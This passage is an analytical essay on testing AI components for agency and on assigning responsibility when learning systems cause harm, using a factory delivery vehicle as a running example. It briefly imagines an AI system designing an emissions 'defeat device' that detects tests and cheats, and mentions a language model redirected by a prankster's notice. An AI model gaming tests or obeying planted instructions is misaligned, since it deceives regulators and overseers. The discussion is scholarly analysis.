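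MEG tests whether a goal predicts a component's behaviour better than chance, while the Bayesian test compares the goal with a simple rule. A thermostat that always switches the heating correctly would get the maximum MEG score for keeping the room warm. So could a motor that always turns as commanded, if the tester took "turn as commanded" to be its goal. A high score therefore can't distinguish the delivery vehicle's route planner from its motor.

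The result also depends on what the tester measures. Every deterministic policy has the maximum score for producing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. Conversely, a route planner that mainly minimises tyre wear could get a misleadingly low score if nobody measured the tyres.

### Tests of language models

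A component may also pursue a goal but fail to reach it because it isn't capable enough. In 2025, Tom Everitt and others proposed measuring a language model's goal-directedness relative to its ability on the parts of a task, and found that goal-directedness differed measurably from performance.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, observed a model's behaviour and inspected its internal workings. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model seemed to respond to the task and not to incidental features of the map.

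The researchers then added a key and a locked door that blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key 17 per cent of the time, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67 per cent of attempts. The model may have had a weak goal of collecting keys, or it may have learned from descriptions of games that keys usually matter, and its moves alone aren't enough to tell which.

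Arghal and colleagues therefore trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activations. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. After the model had reasoned in text about its next move, the activations contained less information about the layout and more about the move. These findings are better evidence that the model was pursuing the goal than the route it took would be alone. Researchers can also use the recovered map to distinguish bad planning from good planning with a wrong map. But probes can also recover information that a model doesn't use.

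In these tests, the researchers supplied the goal. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose which goals to pursue while they learned. People given the same task explored gradually, and their choices varied from person to person. Most of the models either kept exploiting one solution or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. Luck and d'Inverno hold that an autonomous agent generates its own goals, and by that standard this task is a more relevant test than a maze. However, it is only one laboratory task, and a system that chooses goals differently from humans can still be choosing its own goals.

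*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes another recent test, the Functional Intentionality Test. Chiappetta and Mahari proposed it in 2026 and based it on how American court cases and philosophical texts treat intent. One part grades a system's purpose. At level 0, the system only reacts and has no representation of a goal. At level 1, it can restate its goal, but people can easily divert it. At level 4, it directs itself across different contexts. Chiappetta and Mahari intend the levels as thresholds for managing risk.

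The test measures whether a system keeps its goal when instructions are ambiguous or when someone tries to redirect it. It suits a language model that reads notices taped to doors, since someone could use a notice to redirect it. But a route planner should abandon its destination as soon as the dispatcher tells it to, and it would get a low score for purpose if the tester didn't separate authorised changes from hostile ones.

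### Changing what actions lead to

A test based only on what a component actually did might count a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, since it is perfectly suited to stopping the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection to Orseau and colleagues' method. It also points out that when a component makes only one yes-or-no choice, any policy is already so short that describing it by a goal can't make it shorter.

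Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

"Discovering Agents" illustrates its definition of an agent with a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but because it may slip, it has only a 75 per cent chance of ending up on the side it chose. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent, so choosing right finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the cheese is moved so that it is on the left with a probability of 90 per cent, choosing right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, and a mouse that knows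 about the change will go left.

To make this into a test, Kenton and colleagues add mechanism variables to an ordinary causal model. An ordinary variable records what happens on one occasion, such as which side the mouse chose. Its mechanism variable determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for the mouse's choice is the mouse's policy, and the one for the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is.

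Now suppose the delivery vehicle is at a junction between a north aisle and a south aisle. The three ordinary variables are the aisle that the planner picks, the shop where the vehicle comes out, and whether the package reaches a shop that needs it. Their mechanism variables are the planner's policy, the layout of the aisles and the current order. Applied to this case, the procedure has four steps:

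1. The tester changes one variable at a time, holds all the others fixed except one, and checks whether that one responds. Each response becomes an arrow in a diagram. If moving some partitions makes the aisles swap destinations, the planner swaps aisles, so there is an arrow from the layout to the policy. If a different shop needs the package, the planner also swaps, so there is an arrow from the order to the policy.
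2. The tester finds out which things matter to the planner for their own sake. If every shop will now accept the package, the planner has no reason to respond to the layout. Reaching a particular shop was only a means of delivering the package. The arrow from the order remains, because nothing in the model lies beyond delivery.
3. The tester makes both aisles lead to the same shop. The planner's choice now makes no difference, so it should stop responding to the order. If it still responded, the link would be a mechanical one that had nothing to do with consequences.
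4. The arrow from the order to the policy has passed both checks. The algorithm therefore labels the choice of aisle a decision and delivery its goal, and treats connected decisions and goals as belonging to one agent.

The motor fails the test. If mechanics refitted the gears so that a forward turn of the motor drove the vehicle backwards, the motor would still turn the same way for the same current. No arrow therefore reaches its mechanism variable, and the algorithm doesn't label its output a decision. The steering mechanism also fails, even though it constantly corrects the angle of the wheels. If someone reversed the linkage, it would keep pushing the wheels further from the desired angle.

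A component can pass this test only if it has some way of learning about the change. If the tester moves the partitions overnight and leaves the old map in place, a planner that can't learn from its trips will keep driving to the wrong shop and look like a device.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm gives the right diagram under five assumptions. These include that every agent chooses the best available policy in every situation and that the tester can set each mechanism at will. A real yard would meet neither condition fully. The algorithm also merges agents that share a goal. In one of their examples, it assigns a human's and a robot's decisions to a single agent, so it might count a whole fleet of delivery vehicles as one agent.

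### Does a redesign count as adaptation?

Suppose the planner can't learn about the new layout, but an engineer notices the problem and rewrites its software. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a thermostat's heater has changed so that it cools the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

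Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. Once developers freeze a trained policy, it generally won't adapt if the consequences of its actions change, so the policy alone is not an agent. The system that includes training is an agent, because training would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They admit that considering the creation process may seem inconvenient, but argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

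Some frozen programs pass this test. The route planner's code never changes, but it takes a map as input and picks another aisle when the map changes. A frozen language model can do something similar if someone tells it that a door now leads elsewhere. The test is whether information about changed consequences can affect the component's choices without the component being rebuilt.

However, the definition has a weakness, because whether the planner counts as an agent depends on how the tester models the map. If the tester treats the layout as a mechanism, the planner changes its policy when the partitions move. If the tester treats it as an ordinary input that varies from day to day, the planner has one fixed policy for all maps. MacDermott and colleagues make this objection using the mouse example. They describe essentially the same situation with and without mechanism variables, and Kenton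 and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only when those variables are included.

Leaving people out of the model can also change which part of it is labelled a decision. Kenton and colleagues consider a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. In a model of the yard without the engineers, the choice of motor could likewise appear as the motor's own decision, because the engineers would have fitted a stronger motor for heavier packages. Kenton and colleagues accept the thermometer result because somebody did decide what kind of thermometer to make, but anyone who used the diagram to find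 out who decided would wrongly pick the thermometer.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference, so this dependence isn't a defect of particular tests. They define an agent as something that has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that a tester has to make a separate choice before checking each of these four conditions.

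A tester has to decide where the system ends. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. Whether the system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the tester puts in the causal model. Goals are difficult to test for because an observer can ascribe one to almost anything, as Dennett illustrated with a lectern. A policy that maps inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if adapting requires a new response to the same input.

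The delivery vehicle's planner could pass or fail on each condition.

| Condition | A choice that favours calling the planner an agent | A choice that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Include the staff who keep the map up to date | Include only the software, with whatever map it has |
| Source of action | Model the routes and deliveries | Also model the code that the engineers wrote, which settles every route |
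| Goal | Count any goal that predicts the routes better than a simple rule does | Count only goals that the planner set for itself |
| Adaptation | Count any change of route when the map changes | Count only a change in how the planner turns maps into routes |

The argument is persuasive, but Abel and colleagues acknowledge that it is purely philosophical. They give no formal proof and no precise definition of a frame. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that usefulness for prediction or explanation might be one guide.

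They also call the choice of frame "arbitrary", which seems too strong, because a tester may have good reasons to prefer one frame to another. An engineer who wants to know whether the vehicle will cope with a blocked aisle at night, when no staff are on site, should leave the staff outside the boundary. A manager who wants to know whether the whole factory will cope should include them. The two frames give different answers because they address different questions.

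Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, argues that one has to identify an entity before one can consistently ascribe actions, perceptions or goals to it. He proposes doing this mathematically, by looking for patterns in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Part of a living organism, for example, rarely appears without the rest. But he notes that soap bubbles also fit this description, and he does not define the pursuit of goals. A tester who used his measure would rely less on intuition to decide where a thing ends, but would still have to choose that measure over others.

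If Abel and colleagues are right that agency is relative to a frame of reference, a good deal about it remains objective. Speed is also relative to a frame, and physicists still measure it. Once the tester has fixed the hypotheses and their prior weights, anyone with the same record will calculate the same probability that the vehicle is an agent. But physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has yet produced such rules for agency.

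The component's responses don't depend on the frame either. After someone moves the partitions and updates the map, whether the vehicle takes the other aisle is the same in every frame. Some comparisons also change little between frames. A tester who includes the designers in the frame can make both the motor and the planner look like agents, and one who requires self-chosen goals can rule out both. It is much harder to find a frame that applies the same standard to both and makes only the motor an agent.

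A factory that buys a planner could therefore specify the frame in the test. The test might require that when an aisle closes and the map shows the closure, the vehicle finds another route within a minute, without anyone editing the software. The buyer and the supplier could both run that test and agree on the result, even if they disagreed about whether to call the planner an agent.

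## Who answers for a decision that nobody programmed?

The routine that sounds the horn, waits three seconds and reverses out of the bay does only what a programmer specified. If the vehicle backs into someone, an investigator can ask who chose three seconds, who installed the routine in a bay with a blind corner, and who kept using it after a near miss. These people may argue about who contributed most, but nobody will blame the routine.

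Volkswagen's emissions software was also a fixed program. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company's diesel cars contained a "defeat device", software that used the car's sensors to detect an emissions test. During a test, it switched on equipment that reduced emissions. In ordinary driving it switched the equipment off, and emissions rose to up to 40 times the legal limit.

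Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who write about the ethics of computing, use this case to distinguish causal agency from intentional agency. Something has causal agency if it makes a difference to what happens, and intentional agency if its own intentions start the chain of events. The fraud required managers who wanted a car that met both performance targets and emissions standards, engineers who wrote the software, and the software itself. All three helped cause it, but only the people had intentions, so Johnson and Verdicchio hold only the people responsible.

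The people involved still disagreed about who was to blame, and reading the code could only show what the software did. Top managers said the engineers had decided to cheat once they realised the engines would never meet the standard without more investment. But the managers had set both goals, and had allegedly created a culture in which engineers were afraid to report that the goals were out of reach.

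Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI system that designs software. The managers tell it to pass the test without making the car more expensive, and it produces another defeat device. This time nobody wrote the cheating code or asked for it. Johnson and Verdicchio would still look for responsible people, asking whether the managers said that the solution had to be legal, and whether the system's developers ignored that instruction or failed to ask if the law would matter. They think of responsibility as a way of motivating people to prevent harm, which blaming software would not do.

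This is a good reason to look for a person at fault, but there may not be one. The managers might have insisted on a legal solution, and the developers might have tested for cheating and found none. The company could still have to pay, which would encourage it to be careful, but that wouldn't show that it had done wrong.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines often leave people in this position. His argument runs roughly as follows:

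1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns during use can't control or predict its particular actions.
3. The machine is not responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the machine's actions, including some for which our sense of justice demands that somebody should be.

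Matthias assumes that the machine isn't responsible, and argues mainly that people lose control. Normally, he says, a manual describes how a machine will behave, and an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

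Sometimes nobody is responsible, and that needn't be a problem. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. This is an accident, and society shares the cost. But suppose the vehicle steers itself, and learns by storing pictures of the ground it crosses and recording how difficult each stretch was. If it falls into a hole, the technician can say that she gave no command. The programmer can say that the method was suitable, the code was correct, and the decision depended on pictures the vehicle took after it landed.

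Matthias's paper also gives more everyday examples. An adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. A robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child.

Programmers lose control gradually as they move from writing instructions to setting up a process that produces behaviour.

| How people make the program | What they can check |
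|---|---|
| Write each instruction | Every instruction |
| Write facts and rules for a program to reason with | Every fact and rule, but not easily the order in which the program uses them |
| Train a neural network before use | How it responds to test inputs |
| Let a network keep learning during use | How it responded when they tested it, which may have changed since |

A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Its makers can't remove them all without stopping it from learning, so they have to decide which errors to permit.

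Suppose the delivery vehicle's route planner starts to learn from its journey times. It finds that the fastest route in mid-morning is along a strip of ground beside the paint shop, where the workers take their break, and begins to use it. No engineer chose that route, and nothing in the original code refers to the strip.

The responsibility gap, if there is one, comes from learning, not from initiative or goals, so it doesn't match the distinction between agents and objects. A purchased camera unit that keeps learning is an object by the 2020 engineering definition, but its makers and users may still be unable to predict what it will do. A planner that searches a fixed map is an agent, yet engineers with enough time could work out its routes in advance.

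Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines and will have to deal with the gap. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) uses a similar argument to conclude that armies shouldn't deploy weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system identifies them correctly and bombs them for a reason, such as the burden of guarding prisoners.

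Sparrow thinks the programmers of an autonomous weapon are responsible for what it does only if they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns from experience may make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer is a more natural person to hold responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and Sparrow agrees that existing weapons are similar enough to treat the same way. But he thinks it becomes unfair to blame the officer once a weapon really chooses its own targets.

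The army cannot punish the machine either. It could lock the machine up or destroy it, but Sparrow holds that punishment must make the offender suffer, in a way that would leave us feeling we had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for its deaths.

He doesn't expect human approval of each attack to solve the problem for long. Combat may become too fast for people, and an enemy can jam the link to the operator. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on a computer that has already marked each aircraft on the screen as friend or foe.

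Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but are too young to be fully responsible. The comparison also suggests a reply to his argument. People condemn commanders who send children into battle because the commanders controlled that decision, whatever the children did next.

### What the makers did control

Matthias mentions this kind of reply in a footnote. He says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but that this is separate from responsibility for what a lift does on a given day. The first responsibility may be more important in practice. The site manager decides whether the delivery vehicle runs during the mid-morning break and how fast it goes, even though she can't choose each of its turns.

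She may also be able to foresee the kind of accident, even if she can't foresee when it will happen. Matthias doesn't accept statistical foresight as enough, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. But we don't usually require certainty about the particular case before we hold someone responsible. A drunk driver is responsible for hitting a pedestrian even though he couldn't have predicted which pedestrian he would hit, or that he would hit one at all.

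Suppose tests show that the learning planner sends a vehicle across an occupied walkway once in 10,000 trips, and the fleet makes 200 trips a day. Nobody knows which trip it will be, but the manager can expect it to happen about once every 50 days. If she runs the fleet without a barrier, she has accepted that risk on the workers' behalf.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, conclude that there are no responsibility gaps, because when a machine causes harm, either nobody deserves blame or the blame belongs indirectly to designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real issue is whether people build machines with a morally acceptable level of risk. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also denies that technology creates a gap, because he considers moral responsibility flexible enough to cover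 new kinds of machine.

The reply works well for the walkway, where someone has measured the risk, but less well when nobody has thought of the danger. Before anyone imagined that a language model might obey a prankster's notice on a door, nobody could have estimated how often it would. A firm that connects such a model to its vehicles knows that the model will sometimes surprise it, but it is much harder to say whether this general foresight is enough to blame the firm. That probably depends on the worst the model could do and how easily the firm could have limited it.

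Some accidents will happen even if everyone is careful. According to Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but argues that the gaps need not be a problem. Champagne replies that this makes no sense, because calling something a gap in responsibility already implies that it should concern us. He is right if a gap means a harm for which someone ought to be responsible. But we would still need to know how many of these accidents are gaps in that sense, and how many are like the vehicle lost in the Martian sandstorm.

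John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, and making them is a heavy burden. Leaving such a choice to a machine could relieve people of that burden, which might be humane for a dispatcher with one vehicle and two emergencies. But a firm could also use the machine to avoid answering for an ordinary choice, such as buying too few vehicles.

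Even a firm that deserves no blame may owe people an explanation. If the vehicle injures a worker in a way nobody could have foreseen, she can still ask why it turned, and the firm may be unable to tell her. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a gap defective and proposes two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The distinction is useful in the yard because better records would help the firm find out what happened but wouldn't give it more control over the vehicle.

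### People who supervise

Matthias describes programmers who release a machine and then lose control of it. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, focuses on the people who remain involved after its release. He accepts that driverless cars and military robots have a fairly sophisticated form of agency, but denies that they act independently of people. Because humans start, supervise and manage these machines, he describes their actions as a collaboration with the humans in charge. If the delivery vehicle begins to use the strip beside the paint shop, the people who can stop it or update its software are responsible for letting it continue.

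Critics object that current machines lack the abilities that real collaboration requires, and that it would be simpler to treat them as instruments. This makes little difference to who is responsible, because people are also responsible for how they use their instruments. A dispatcher, for example, can have a duty to stop a vehicle even if the vehicle is only an instrument.

A more serious difficulty is that the supervisor may be unable to supervise. Suppose one dispatcher watches 40 vehicles, and each makes a routing decision every 30 seconds. That is 80 decisions a minute, too many for her to check. She can notice that vehicles keep using the strip and block it off, but she can't prevent the first accident there. If the firm still calls her the responsible person, it is blaming her for decisions she couldn't control.

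Checking every decision would also defeat the purpose of many machines. Matthias discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely to miss a cancer. An expert could catch the false alarms, but a clinic with an expert to check every image wouldn't need the system.

### Designing control in

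Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven approach the problem through design. They take the phrase "meaningful human control" from debates about weapons and ask what would give people such control over an autonomous system. They propose two conditions, called tracking and tracing, which don't require anyone to approve each action.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant people's moral reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The workers' safety is a reason not to drive through a group of them on their break. A vehicle that learns only from journey times doesn't track that reason, even if it has never hit anyone. If it recognised people and went round them, it would track the reason at least in part, even with nobody watching it.

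The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. A manager who signs a form without knowing that the planner learns fails the first requirement, and an engineer who understands the planner perfectly but believes that safety is entirely the customer's concern fails the second. This is more demanding than putting a human "in the loop", since a person can approve decisions without understanding them.

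The Volkswagen case shows why it matters whose reasons a system tracks. The defeat device responded precisely to its designers' reason for having it, which was to pass the test, but not to the public's reasons for wanting a test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, so they wouldn't count the software as a success. Engineers still need to decide whose reasons to include before they can test for tracking. In the yard, for example, the paint shop wants its deliveries quickly and the workers want a safe place to sit.

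The two conditions are requirements for building a system, and they only indirectly determine who is to blame if people build it badly. A firm is at fault for failing to appoint someone who understood the planner if it could have done so. But it may be impossible for anyone to understand a large language model well enough. A strict reading of the conditions would then rule out using such a model for dangerous tasks, which is close to Sparrow's conclusion about weapons.

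### Could the machine answer for itself?

The other way to close the gap is to argue that the machine can be responsible. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defend a limited version. They count something as an agent if it interacts with its environment, can change its state without an outside trigger, and can adapt the rules by which it changes state. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They don't require it to have a mind, and they separate accountability from responsibility. In their view, a program can be accountable as the source of a harm, and people can respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it, without supposing that it deserves blame.

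The learning planner could be a moral agent on this view, but the view's notion of accountability doesn't include a duty to explain decisions. Engineers also modify and remove faulty brakes, but that doesn't excuse anyone from explaining why the brakes failed. The view gives people a reason to examine the planner itself, but it doesn't give the injured worker anyone to question.

Johnson calls computer systems moral entities but not moral agents. They are part of the moral world because people build purposes into them, and the defeat device was not neutral. But they have no intentions of their own, which she thinks moral agency requires. In a joint analysis, she and Verdicchio admit that they have no decisive evidence that computation could never produce something like human intentions, but add that those who expect it to do so have no evidence that it could.

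Christian List compares AI systems with companies and other organised groups. A company can pursue goals that differ from those of any one employee, and many people think it can be responsible for what it does. List argues that an AI system might also be responsible for its actions if it could make judgements about right and wrong, had the information it needed, and could act on those judgements. He doesn't claim that existing systems meet these conditions. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers liability to someone else.

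Groups can produce decisions that are hard to assign to any member. Suppose three managers must decide whether the vehicles may run at night, which they should do only if the lighting is adequate and the brakes are reliable. One manager thinks both conditions hold, another thinks only the lighting is adequate, and the third thinks only the brakes are reliable. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass two to one and the vehicles run, although two of the three managers think they shouldn't. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a proof by Braham and van Hees that a procedure of this general kind can avoid both responsibility gaps and what they call fragmentation only if one person decides everything. So gaps can arise without any machine, and people still use committees despite them.

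The comparison with companies is weaker when it comes to consequences. A fine takes money from a company's owners, and managers may lose their jobs over a scandal, so people inside the company have reasons to change how it behaves. If the route planner were fined, its owner would have to pay.

Although Sifakis thinks no current AI system meets his conditions for responsibility, his 2026 article suggests a way to check whether an agent acts responsibly. An agent acts irresponsibly if it performs an action while knowing that the norms in its knowledge base forbid it. If it doesn't know that the action is forbidden, it isn't responsible for taking it.

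To apply this test, an investigator has to examine the agent's internal workings. If the delivery vehicle drives past a stop sign, a video can't show whether the planner lacked the rule or ranked an urgent delivery above it. Sifakis therefore wants agents to store their goals, norms and knowledge in a form that people can read. But the test isn't enough on its own, because a developer could make an agent blameless by leaving out the rule about stop signs. We don't excuse ignorance in people who should have known better, and the developer should have known that the vehicle needed the rule.

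The same questions are harder to answer for language models, because these systems can discuss norms and give reasons for what they do. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps. One holds that a sufficiently complex AI system could in principle have the rationality, interactivity and normative judgement that moral agency requires. The other holds that current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or intentionality, or that they only act in accordance with reasons but not because of them. The paper endorses the view that accountability can't pass to machines.

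*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about all models built on the transformer, the design behind most language models. It argues that responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", which depends on authorship, free will and intrinsic intentionality, meaning that thoughts are about something in themselves, not only because someone interprets them that way. Suppose a language model tells the paint shop that a delivery will arrive by ten. Programmers could store the promise and have the model check it every minute, much as Shoham's AGENT-0 kept a list of its commitments. The model still wouldn't be committed to anything by the paper's standard. Someone who thinks commitment means reliably keeping promises will disagree, and testing the model's behaviour probably won't settle the disagreement.

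Being an agent in the engineering sense doesn't make a component responsible on any of these views. The route planner takes the initiative and pursues goals, but each author requires more than that for responsibility.

| Author or work | What else is required |
|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Ability to adapt its own rules and to cause moral good or evil, which makes it accountable but not responsible |
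| Johnson | Intentions of its own |
| List | Moral judgement, the necessary information, and control over its actions |
| Sparrow | Ability to suffer from punishment in a way that matters morally |
| Sifakis | Intent, accountability, understanding of norms, and ability to bear consequences |
| *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* | Authorship, free will and intrinsic intentionality |

Engineers could perhaps build List's conditions into a planner and test for them, but they have no agreed way to test for suffering or intrinsic intentionality. A firm therefore can't show that its planner has either, and a court or an injured worker has no reason to believe a firm that says it does.

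*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can grant for practical reasons. It warns that with autonomous AI agents, responsibility may become too diffuse to have any force, especially when many of them interact. A society might then make an agent subject to sanctions without first deciding whether it is conscious, which could help when nobody can find the agent's owner. The delivery vehicle, however, has an owner, a manufacturer and a site manager, and treating its planner as a person would let each of them shift blame onto it.

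## How can responsibility be divided within one system?

Suppose the delivery vehicle hits a worker on the walkway. The route planner chose to cross there, the camera failed to detect her, and the supervisor saw her on a screen but didn't press the stop button. Each of these is a cause, because the collision would not have happened without it, but listing the causes doesn't show how much each one mattered.

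Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this by counting changes. For each factor, they find the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor alone. If that number is k, the factor's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. The main example is an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the winner's six voters has degree 1, because the result would have been different if any one of them had switched. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other people have to switch before any single vote decides the result, so each voter has degree 1/6.

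In the collision, the planner's choice, the camera's missed detection and the supervisor's silence each have a degree of responsibility of 1, because changing any one of them would have saved the worker. The planner was pursuing a goal and the supervisor is a person, but neither fact affects the measure.

Now suppose the planner set a speed too high for the vehicle to stop in time, and the brakes were too worn to stop it even at the proper speed. Either fault alone would have kept the vehicle from stopping in time. Correcting one would make a difference only if the other were already corrected, so each fault has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. American courts often don't reduce responsibility in this way. Chockler and Halpern mention the rule of joint and several liability, under which the victim can recover the full amount from whichever wrongdoer is able to pay.

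The measure can also help engineers before anything goes wrong. Suppose the vehicle has three sensors, any one of which can make it stop. When all three detect a worker, each has degree 1/3 for the stop, because the other two would have to fail before the stop depended on it alone. Chockler and Halpern suggest treating a low degree as a sign that a system tolerates faults. Backup sensors make collisions rarer, but they don't lower each sensor's degree of responsibility for a collision that does happen. If all three miss the worker, each has degree 1 for the collision, since any one of them could have prevented it.

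### Degrees are not shares

In the first collision the degrees add up to 3, so a court couldn't use them to divide a bill. The degrees also don't reflect the size of each person's contribution. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a porch that can hold 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They give both people degree 1/2 and suggest adding weights to the formula so that the first person gets more. But the porch would have held if either person had stayed away. Since no other fact has to change for either person's action to make the difference, both people have degree 1 under Chockler and Halpern's own definition and under the weighted formula.

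Halpern was also working on a version that uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. The factors are added one at a time in every possible order, and each factor's share is the fraction of orders in which it completes the set. The planner, the camera and the supervisor would each get 1/3. These shares add up to 1, but they depend on how many factors are listed. If an investigator adds the wet floor as a fourth necessary condition, each share falls to 1/4, so everyone involved in the accident has a reason to suggest more conditions.

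The degrees of responsibility also depend on what the model includes. Suppose the camera misses the worker and the brakes are also broken. In a simple model, either fault is enough for a collision, so each gets 1/2. A more detailed model includes whether a command to brake reached the brakes. None did, so the broken brakes played no part in this collision and get 0. The camera gets 1, or 1/2 if the modeller excludes the odd case in which broken brakes receive a command and the vehicle stops anyway.

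Chockler and Halpern discuss a case with the same structure, in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have. They think a court would probably still hold Billy partly responsible. A mechanic who approved the broken brakes is in much the same position as Billy, because he did his job badly but didn't cause this collision.

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) sees the answer's dependence on the model as an advantage, because people can then argue about which model describes the world better. This seems to be an advantage for the brakes, where the vehicle's log would show whether a command arrived, but less of one when there is no log.

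### What people believed

The people who build a vehicle have to make their decisions before they know what will happen. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a second measure, the degree of blame. It is the expected degree of responsibility, given what someone believed before acting:

degree of blame = sum of (probability of each situation × degree of responsibility in it)

Responsibility and blame can be divided differently among the same agents. Suppose a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

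Suppose the integrator, the firm that built the camera into the vehicle, thought there was a 2 per cent chance that the camera would fail in a way that decided whether someone got hit. If each such case counts fully, the integrator's degree of blame for fitting the camera is 0.02. Then the camera's manufacturer reports that low sun blinds this model, which raises the integrator's estimate to 30 per cent. If the integrator leaves the camera in place, its degree of blame rises to 0.3, even though the camera hasn't changed. If worn brakes would have caused the collision anyway in a third of those cases, each of that third counts for only a half, and the integrator's degree of blame is 0.25.

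Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Judged by what he believed, his degree of blame is 0. A lawyer would argue that the court should use the beliefs he ought to have had, because the literature documented the danger and he should have checked the patient's blood pressure. By that standard, the integrator's degree of blame is 0.3 even if nobody at the firm read the manufacturer's report.

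One can also calculate the degree of blame with hindsight, which can change the result a great deal. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. A cold costs the neighbour $300, so the spraying costs him $30 on average. But once he has caught a cold, there is a one in three chance that the spraying was a cause, which suggests damages of $100. They report that different legal theories have used the beliefs someone had, should have had, and had afterwards.

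A low degree of blame doesn't mean a risk was acceptable, because the formula gives the same 0.02 for a 2 per cent chance of denting a shelf and a 2 per cent chance of killing someone.

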